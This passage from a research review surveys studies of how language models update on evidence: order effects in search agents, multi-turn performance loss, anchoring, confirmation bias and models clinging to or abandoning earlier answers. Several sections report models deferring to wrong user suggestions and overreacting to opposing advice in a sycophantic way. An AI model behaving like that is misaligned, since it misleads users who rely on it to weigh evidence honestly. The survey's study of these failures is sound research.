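A chat assistant that answers on every turn resembles the step-by-step group, and a standard RAG system resembles people who judge once at the end. The comparison is loose because the early evidence is usually still in the prompt, so the language model does not have to remember it.

### Updating compared with a Gaussian process

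In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested step-by-step updating by showing language models points on an unknown curve one at a time and asking them to predict the rest of the curve after each new point. For comparison, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that maintains a probability distribution over possible curves. They presented the points with the most informative first, with the least informative first or in random order. The study used models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and did not ask them to reason in writing.

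The Gaussian process became steadily more confident and reached the same final state whatever order the points came in. The language models' confidence, measured by the probability they gave to the digits they wrote, fell at first and then recovered. The low point came earlier when the informative points came first. When the uninformative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer while learning little. The order could also change their final predictions.

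The dip in confidence may be reasonable, since a reasoner who is unsure what kind of curve it is dealing with could become less confident after a surprising value. A Gaussian process with fixed settings calculates its uncertainty from where the points lie, not from their values, so a surprising value does not affect its uncertainty. Reaching different conclusions from the same points is harder to defend.

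Step-by-step tests can also show how much each piece of evidence changes a model's estimate. Igoe and colleagues asked models for a probability at each count of biological records from zero to sixteen, and found that every model overreacted. Qwen3 without reasoning changed its estimate about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. People can underreact. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

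Overreaction does not by itself cause an order effect. If a model multiplies the weight of every document by eight, the total is the same in any order. But the model will be far too confident after one or two documents, which matters if it has to give an answer or choose its next search at that point.

### Conversations that reveal a task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when they receive a task gradually. They took instructions from existing tests, including programming, database and arithmetic tasks, and split each one into pieces that together held the same information. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the conversation version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready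 for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate. The right answer is five hours, but a model that responds before it learns about the melting will probably answer three.

Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message, to check that splitting and rewording the instruction had not made the task harder. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

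All the models did worse in conversation. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% when it arrived in pieces, and it fell even in conversations of only two turns. The paper also gives the loss as 39% in its abstract and 35% in a summary figure, although a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative loss of 28%. The figures may differ because the averages were calculated in different ways.

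Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task many times and compared the best and worst runs. The best runs were only a little worse in conversation than with the full instruction, but the gap between the best and worst runs was considerably larger. The models could still do the tasks, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

The researchers attribute this largely to premature answers. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on those solutions when new information arrived. Draft-first designs risk the same early commitment, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because the conversations also differ from the single message in length and in when the information arrives. To measure the effect of the earlier answer alone, an experimenter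 would have to replay that answer while holding the evidence fixed.

The simulated conversations were in some ways easier than real ones. They always supplied enough information in the end, and they stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could make several attempts. But the models weren't told that more information was coming. The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the loss may be a different size in current systems.

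### When searching in steps beats having everything

Receiving evidence in steps can also help. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) used 1,186 chemistry questions that require a chain of one to four facts from different documents. In one condition, the model received exactly the paragraphs used to build the question. In the other, it searched for the evidence itself, in up to five rounds. After each round, it wrote a partial answer stating what it had established so far, then either searched again or finished.

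Eleven models were more accurate on average with the step-by-step search (80.9%) than with the ideal evidence (69.1%), so the ideal evidence did not set an upper limit. Their average accuracy with no documents was 37.2%.

Much of this advantage came from being able to reason. When given the ideal evidence, GPT-4o replied in only ten tokens on average, while the search procedure required it to write out intermediate results. The researchers therefore gave three of the models the ideal evidence again and told them to reason step by step.

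| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, with reasoning | Search in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Reasoning alone closed about four-fifths of the gap, which leaves three or four points for searching in steps. Writing more does not alone explain those points, because the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when reasoning over the ideal evidence than while searching, yet was three points less accurate. Searching in steps may help a model focus on one link of the chain at a time, and may also turn up useful passages outside the minimum set.

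These results are compatible with those of Laban and colleagues because the two settings differ in what the model knows at the start and what it must write along the way. In the chemistry study, the model sees the whole question at the start, so it can tell which facts are missing and look them up. It can also write a partial answer without claiming to have finished. In each round, it sees the latest ten passages in full but no more than two from each earlier round. In the conversations, the model does not know what is missing and cannot look it up, and all its earlier attempts stay in the transcript.

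Searching still caused some errors. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it searched, but it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly with the ideal evidence, for a net gain of 2.7 points. After searching, models also got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without documents, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

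It is less clear how often the models corrected themselves during a search. GPT-4o's second query left out the key chemical from its first partial answer 47% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model dropping a weak first hypothesis. But they introduced the same measure as a sign that a model had lost track of its own findings, and the results could reflect either.

On questions that the models could not answer without documents, accuracy was 61.5% when a model stopped searching too early, with too little evidence, and 74.2% when it stopped at a suitable point. More searching would not have fixed most of the remaining errors, however, because in 87% of the wrong answers, the passages that the model had retrieved already contained the right evidence.

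### Swapping two search results

Unlike the chemistry study, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) controlled what ten agents saw at the start of a search, then tracked what they did next. Xiao and Yu generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with one question and 19 to 29 very short documents. The people and events were invented, so the models could not answer from memory. An agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three results with a short snippet of each, or open a document to read it in full. Each main comparison used 200 worlds.

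One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents gave the right answer, Ines Ashdown, and two gave Maren Morrow. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting each answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the two relevant results, changed nothing else, and measured how much more often the agent adopted the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first.

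For comparison, they gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without a search tool, and varied which one came first. The table shows the increase in wrong answers, in percentage points, and how often the searching agents declined to choose a candidate.

| Model | Searching | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
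| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The effect of the swap was clear in nine of the ten agents. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. With all the evidence supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. GLM-5's figure is small mainly because it rarely chose an answer. With the wrong document first, it chose one in only about 9% of trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

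These are by far the largest order effects described so far, but the two columns are not directly comparable. Agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. An agent that read both relevant documents on the first page had one source for each candidate, while the models that received everything had three sources for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Position can settle a tie much more easily than it can overturn a majority. Some models also could show little effect when they received everything, because they rarely gave the wrong answer in either order. GLM-5 declined to choose in about two-thirds of those trials. Xiao and Yu treat the second column as a reference point, not a matched test.

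The size of the effect also depends on the rules of the search. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents could exceed the limit of three calls by making several at once, and the effect for Opus 5 was only 7 points. When the researchers enforced the limit strictly, the effect rose to 36 points. It changed much less for the other agents.

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 usually didn't open the document supporting the right answer, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened it but still adopted the wrong answer. Opus 5 opened it in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. Sol opened it in 193 trials and adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them.

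### Dead ends

A search can also go wrong because the agent keeps following an unproductive chain of documents. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that require a chain of four documents. They began each agent's transcript with up to ten invented search steps that followed a different, unproductive chain, then gave the agent twelve calls of its own. They counted a change of strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

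A long transcript might hinder an agent whatever it contains, so the researchers also wrote neutral histories of searches for irrelevant documents, with the same structure and nearly the same length as the dead-end histories. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every trial without a history, in 87% after a neutral history and in 23.5% after a dead-end history, so most of the drop came from the content of the failed work. Seven other agents changed strategy 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after a dead-end history than after a neutral one, and MiniMax showed no difference. The researchers did not test Fable 5 because its safety system blocks invented tool histories.

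People may persist with a failing plan to justify the effort they have already spent. If the agents behaved similarly, they should persist more with work presented as their own. Xiao and Yu described the same steps either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference in any model. Qwen3-Next's results leaned in the opposite direction, with fewer changes of strategy when the steps were attributed to the previous assistant. The text of the failed steps seems to matter more than who is said to have written them.

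The invented histories show how a dead end affects an agent that continues searching. In a looser follow-up, the researchers rigged the first five searches so that the agents reached the dead end through their own searching. Many stopped before they reached a normal search. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 39% of trials, and Opus 5 in nearly all of them. Opus 5 then changed strategy 85% of the time.

### Testing a favoured guess

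An agent that already has a hypothesis must choose what to check. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Failing to Falsify*, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they tried to find it by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with 8, 10, 12. That triple fitted, but the real rule was any three increasing numbers, so the test could not reveal their mistake. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it, because that triple fits the rule but not the guess.

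Jhaveri and colleagues ran a similar game with eleven models, giving them up to 45 turns to find each rule. For each model, they divided the number of proposed triples that didn't fit its current guess by the number that did. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

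The ratio does not fully explain success. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before replying, its success rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Testing examples that fit a guess is also not always a bias, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can still get a "no" and reveal the error. The hidden rules in this study were generally broad, so that strategy was less useful here than it might be elsewhere.

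The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to construct a triple that was opposite in some way to its last one. In the other, they asked it to find two complementary rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. Jhaveri and colleagues report that success rose from 42% to 56% on average, figures that match the average for the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that did not, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

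### Where a wrong suggestion does its damage

In the rule game, the model comes up with its own hypothesis, but search agents often get one from the user. Xiao and Yu added a sentence to some questions. In it, the user named a wrong answer, expressed some doubt and asked the agent to check it. The agent could make eight calls, and the test environment contained three documents for each candidate answer. First-hand records from the time supported the right answer, and later records supported the wrong one.

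The wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points. The researchers detected no loss in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and they left out Fable 5 because of its missing responses. For the six affected agents, they also recorded whether the suggestion made an agent less likely to find any document supporting the right answer, less likely to open one, or more likely to answer incorrectly after opening one. The last column shows how often agents that had opened such a document adopted the suggested answer.

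| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Drop in finding counter-evidence (points) | Drop in opening it (points) | Wrong even after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

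Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. When the user suggested a name, it appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. These queries don't necessarily show a bias toward confirming the suggestion, since searching for the name is an obvious way to check it. But the search tool matches words, so queries containing the name returned documents that contained it and missed the evidence against it.

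Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but often didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it about as often as they did without a suggestion, or slightly less often, but still gave the suggested answer more often, so the suggestion affected how they used what they had read. Even without a suggestion, MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 23% of the trials in which it had opened a document supporting the right one.

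A user's suggestion differs from an agent's own first answer because the agent may trust the user or try to please them. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so deferring to the user could also help. Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by −6 to +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement in GLM-5. But an agent has no basis for guessing who wrote an invented book, so its hypothesis may be vague or tentative. The weak effect therefore does not show that agents readily abandon well-founded answers of their own.

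### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two possible remedies on six of the agents, again with the wrong suggestion in place. One instruction told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The other told them to read at least one source for each candidate they had seen. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

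| Model | Opened counter-evidence (search against the hypothesis) | Accuracy (search against the hypothesis) | Accuracy (read both sides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next usually answered correctly when they read the counter-evidence, but they had not been reading it. Telling them to search for evidence against the hypothesis addresses that fault. Telling Luna and Sol to read both sides helped less, probably because an agent can do so only for candidates it has already found.

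GLM-5 was already opening the counter-evidence without the instruction. With the instruction, it gained 30 points but barely changed which documents it opened, so the instruction must have affected how it used them or how readily it chose an answer. Sonnet 4.6 had no detectable problem for the instruction to fix.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Its main fault came after reading, so reading more did not address it. The experiment does not show why it got worse. The first instruction, taken literally, could lead an agent that already favours the right answer to look for reasons to doubt it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the instruction to read both sides mentions no leading hypothesis and did slightly more harm. An agent that weighs conflicting documents badly may also have more chances to be misled when it opens more of them.

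## How an earlier answer holds the model

Comparing conversations with single prompts cannot isolate the effect of an earlier answer, so other experiments change only whether the prompt contains one. The simplest version uses a number unrelated to the question, so that any effect it has on the model's answer is anchoring.

### Irrelevant numbers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African after a wheel stopped at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Psychologists summarize such results with the anchor index, which is the gap between the two median estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors, here the wheel's numbers. In this experiment it is 20/55,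 or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the median estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave eleven models 100 questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. For sixty of these, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (the anchor), such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers collected 100 estimates after a high anchor and 100 after a low one. The other forty questions came with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a slot machine stopping at 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican.

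They counted a two-step question as anchored if the two sets of estimates differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. For the irrelevant sentences, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%.

| Model | Anchor index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-sentence questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
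| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Across both kinds of question, the anchoring rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to about 61% for the smallest model. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably overstate the effect in current models.

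The measures also have weaknesses. The 20% criterion counts changes in either direction, so ordinary variation between samples raises the count. The anchor in a two-step question may also be relevant to the answer. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is a plausible number, and a model with no other information about fjords could reasonably base its estimate on it. A number from a slot machine carries no such information, and it had less effect on most of the models.

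Valencia-Clavijo measured the probability that six small, older models assigned to each answer from 0% to 100%, using questions like the original one. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the average answer by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the human experiment, though the increase was much larger for some models and questions. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so we can't conclude from them that people are more susceptible to anchoring.

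### Where the number acts

Two lines of research examine how the number influences the answer. Attribution studies measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output. Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts, ran the models on all sixteen combinations and calculated the number's average effect on the log probability of each answer. The results often didn't match the models' behavior. GPT-Neo, for example, tended to give higher estimates after the high anchor even though the number's measured contribution had fallen. One likely reason is that the measure averages over all 101 answers, so it shows whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it shifts probability from low percentages to high ones.

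In the other line of research, Huang and colleagues copied internal states between runs of Llama-3.1-8B with intact and corrupted prompts, one place at a time, to see which states affected the estimate. In ten anchored questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the estimate only in the first half of the layers. The model's own one-word reply had almost no effect. In this test, the pull seems to come from the number in the question rather than from the model having already answered "higher" or "lower".

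Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine options. If the right answer is 27 days and the slot machine stops at 49, both 27 and 49 are among the options. The researchers tracked the difference

m = score(correct option) − score(anchor option)

where the scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. They compared each prompt with a control in which a string of X's replaced the number. The anchor lowered m on average in all four Qwen and Llama models they tested.

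They then ranked the network's components, and separately the connections between them, by how much each contributed to the change in m. To check a ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts at their values from the control prompt, set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the original m came back. On a scale where 1 means that even very small sets recover everything, connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 and components 0.60 to 0.71. The earlier answer therefore seems to influence the model through many specific connections, with no single biased part to switch off.

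Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and the connections found with one worked almost as well for the other. These connections were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Training a model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered. The base Qwen model recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect with the top 5% of its own connections, but only 29% with the top 5% from its instruction-trained version. A repair that targets specific connections would need retesting after each round of training.

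### How far reasoning reduces the pull

The thinking models in the table do best overall, but DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on only about two fewer questions than GPT-4o (25% of all questions versus 27%). Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models. This is a fairer test than comparing different models, because the model stays the same.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, all questions anchored | Qwen2.5-7B, all questions anchored |
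|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| An extra turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then rethinking | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The extra turn, the simplest form of a second look, did not reduce anchoring in either model. The last remedy, having the model reason out a standard for judging the question before it answered, helped with some anchors in some models. In the two-step test, it lowered the share of anchored questions from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But on questions with an irrelevant sentence, Qwen's share rose from 35% to 50%.

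DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the anchor shifted its answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about other considerations dilutes the anchor's effect. It is also possible that the model discusses the anchor because it has no other information about the question.

A model's confidence also seems to affect how easily an anchor sways it. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when they were not, whether or not their answers were correct. A model's resistance to an anchor is therefore poor evidence that its answer is correct.

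### A draft shown or hidden

A model's draft reflects the model's information about the question, unlike a random number from a slot machine, so keeping it may be reasonable. To test whether a model gives its draft too much weight, an experimenter needs to know how confident the model was before it saw the draft again. This is difficult with people because they remember what they said, but an experimenter can record a language model's first answer and then delete it from the transcript.

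Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier answer affects its later one in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Each trial in their experiment has four steps.

1. The model chooses between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers record its choice and the probability it gave to each option, rescaled to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible.
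2. The second prompt repeats the question. It either shows the model's answer or has "xx" in its place.
3. The prompt reports advice from another language model with a stated accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it or is blank.
4. The model gives its final answer, and the researchers record the probabilities again.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves, instead of using a second model, so that they could control it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions in 36 versions each. They counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the model could not see its first answer.

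| Advice | Changed, answer shown | Changed, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | near 0% |
| Opposes | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% is calculated from the reported figures. When the model received no advice and could not see its earlier answer, its changes came mostly from chance, because it picks its answer at random in proportion to its probabilities, and partly from the different wording of the second prompt. Showing the answer eliminated these changes. It also made the model more confident, raising the probability of the first choice by 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new fact about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

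The model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when it was shown neither its earlier answer nor any advice. When it was shown its earlier answer, it was overconfident by 21 points, as if it counted the answer as evidence separate from the knowledge that produced it.

### Opposing advice moves the model too far

Bayes' rule determines how much the advice should matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is 80% sure of its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's initial odds are 4 to 1 in favor of its answer, and the advice is 7 to 3 against it, so the new odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1. The model should now be 63% sure and should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer.

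When its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. In the example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. The researchers also found the confidence level above which Gemma kept its hidden answer more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should keep the answer above | Usually kept it above |
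|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows the oddest result. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, the model changed many answers it had good reason to keep, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss and the prompt stated this.

Gemma overreacted more to opposing advice than to supporting advice. When its answer was hidden, supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, opposing advice moved its confidence about twice as far as it should have, even after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever they are talking to, would not by itself explain this difference, but the researchers suggest that training on human ratings may play a part.

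The two biases work against each other when the model sees both its answer and opposing advice. The table gives the results for opposing advice in four models. The last two columns show how far each model's confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value.

| Model | Changed, shown | Changed, hidden | Confidence error, shown | Confidence error, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | +9 points | −30 points |
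| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | +1 point | −34 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | −25 points | −31 points |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | not measured | not measured |

Hiding the earlier answer replaced anchoring with over-correction. Both Gemma models were closer to the Bayesian value when they could see their answer, because the unjustified boost in confidence offset most of their overreaction to the advice. GPT-4o followed opposing advice whether or not its answer was visible. Without advice, it did show the bias, changing 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, behaved much like the Gemma models, so reasoning did not remove the bias, though the researchers could test it on only 150 questions per condition. They dropped a fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, from the main analysis because it couldn't follow the advice.

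These rates measure how often the model changed its answer, not how often a change fixed or introduced an error. The researchers chose the advice without regard to whether it was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether a system with real advisers would get more answers right by hiding the draft.

### Copying, missing knowledge and authorship

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it, without using the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that the model could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. A model that only copied would keep wrong and right answers equally often. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently using the question. The test is less informative about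 hard questions, where the model cannot easily detect that the visible answer is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the bias arises because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could look up the answer. The model still changed its answer about half as often when it could see its first one (17.2% of the time against 33.2%). This result matters for draft-first designs because it suggests that the bias can survive when the prompt contains the evidence.

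In the last control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma's final answer differed from the first one 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it could not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. The prompt also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, however, which is a reason to discount its answer that did not apply to Gemma's own. (Whether a model finds errors more easily in somebody else's work is a separate question.)

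If the effect depends on authorship, it matters whether a draft-first prompt presents the draft as the model's own. The unattributed candidate answer in *Return or Revise?* is closer to this last control, while a chat assistant reviewing its own previous message is closer to the main experiment.

The boost in confidence need not grow as the conversation continues. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that models would state higher confidence over five turns as they built on their own answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about 3 points less confident. Most of that fall came from open-ended questions, where Claude's stated confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, all three models started near 100%, which left little room for an increase. A model's stated confidence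 can also differ from the token probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues measured. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

### A draft omits the strength of its evidence

You can't tell from an answer alone how easily new evidence should change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both would put the chance of heads at 50%, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more.

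Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how much earlier evidence counts when a model sees new evidence. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 tosses or just the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. From this they calculated the belief's weight, which is the number of new tosses the old evidence counted for. An ideal observer's weight would be 64 in both cases. The models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 with the full record and from 9 to 151 with the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

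When the models reasoned first and wrote the counts down, the weight was 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that a model keeps an answer without the evidence behind it, and works out the weight again from the text it rereads. If so, a draft that is only a name gives the model no basis for judging how readily to change it, and the model may hold on to it too firmly in one prompt and abandon it too easily in another. A draft that includes its reasons might work better. But the models relied on the written counts even when these were wrong, so a draft with bad reasons could get more weight than it deserves. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary factual questions.

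### Wrong answers replayed before the evidence

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran the test closest to a draft-first design. They asked four open models hard research questions without giving them any documents, and kept the wrong answers. They then asked each question again, placing the model's own wrong answer before the evidence. The 709 questions gave 26,665 combinations of model, question, evidence and wording.

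The earlier answer appeared in one of three ways, or not at all. In the hedged version, the assistant's message read "My best guess is", followed by the answer and "but I'm not sure." In the confident version, it read "The answer is", followed by the answer. In the third, the user claimed to be certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it.

The evidence in the prompt also varied across four levels: no passages, passages on the topic that were not evidence for the question, relevant passages without the answer, and relevant passages with the answer. For each question and level, the passages and their order stayed the same whatever the earlier answer looked like. The table shows how often each model repeated the wrong answer, with the hedged version first and the confident version second.

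| Passages supplied | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% / 95% | 90% / 97% | 78% / 95% | 52% / 72% |
| On topic only | 16% / 38% | 64% / 89% | 31% / 50% | 41% / 63% |
| Relevant, without the answer | 12% / 26% | 43% / 75% | 15% / 29% | 18% / 36% |
| Relevant, with the answer | 0.4% / 2.1% | 7.5% / 27.5% | 0.4% / 0.6% | 1.6% / 3.0% |

The first row is expected, since a model with no new information has little reason to change its answer. Some repeats in the next two rows would also have happened anyway, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it wrong the same way again. The comparison between wordings avoids this problem because the wrong answer and the passages are identical. With passages that lacked the answer, the confident wording, which left "I'm not sure" out of the draft, raised repetition by 14 to 32 points.

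When the passages contained the correct answer, three of the four models almost always dropped their wrong answer. The next table shows accuracy with these passages when there was no earlier answer, and the change in percentage points when there was one.

| Model | Accuracy, no earlier answer | Change, confident earlier answer | Change, insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
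| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, lost 102 correct answers under the confident wording and gained 18. It was also by far the worst of the four models at answering from the passages when it was shown no earlier answer. Each model was tested on different questions because each had got different ones wrong, but the contrast holds for the 122 questions that all four had missed. On those, Nemotron repeated a confident wrong answer 25 times even though the passage contained the right one, while the other models each did so one to four times.

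### Abstaining and giving in

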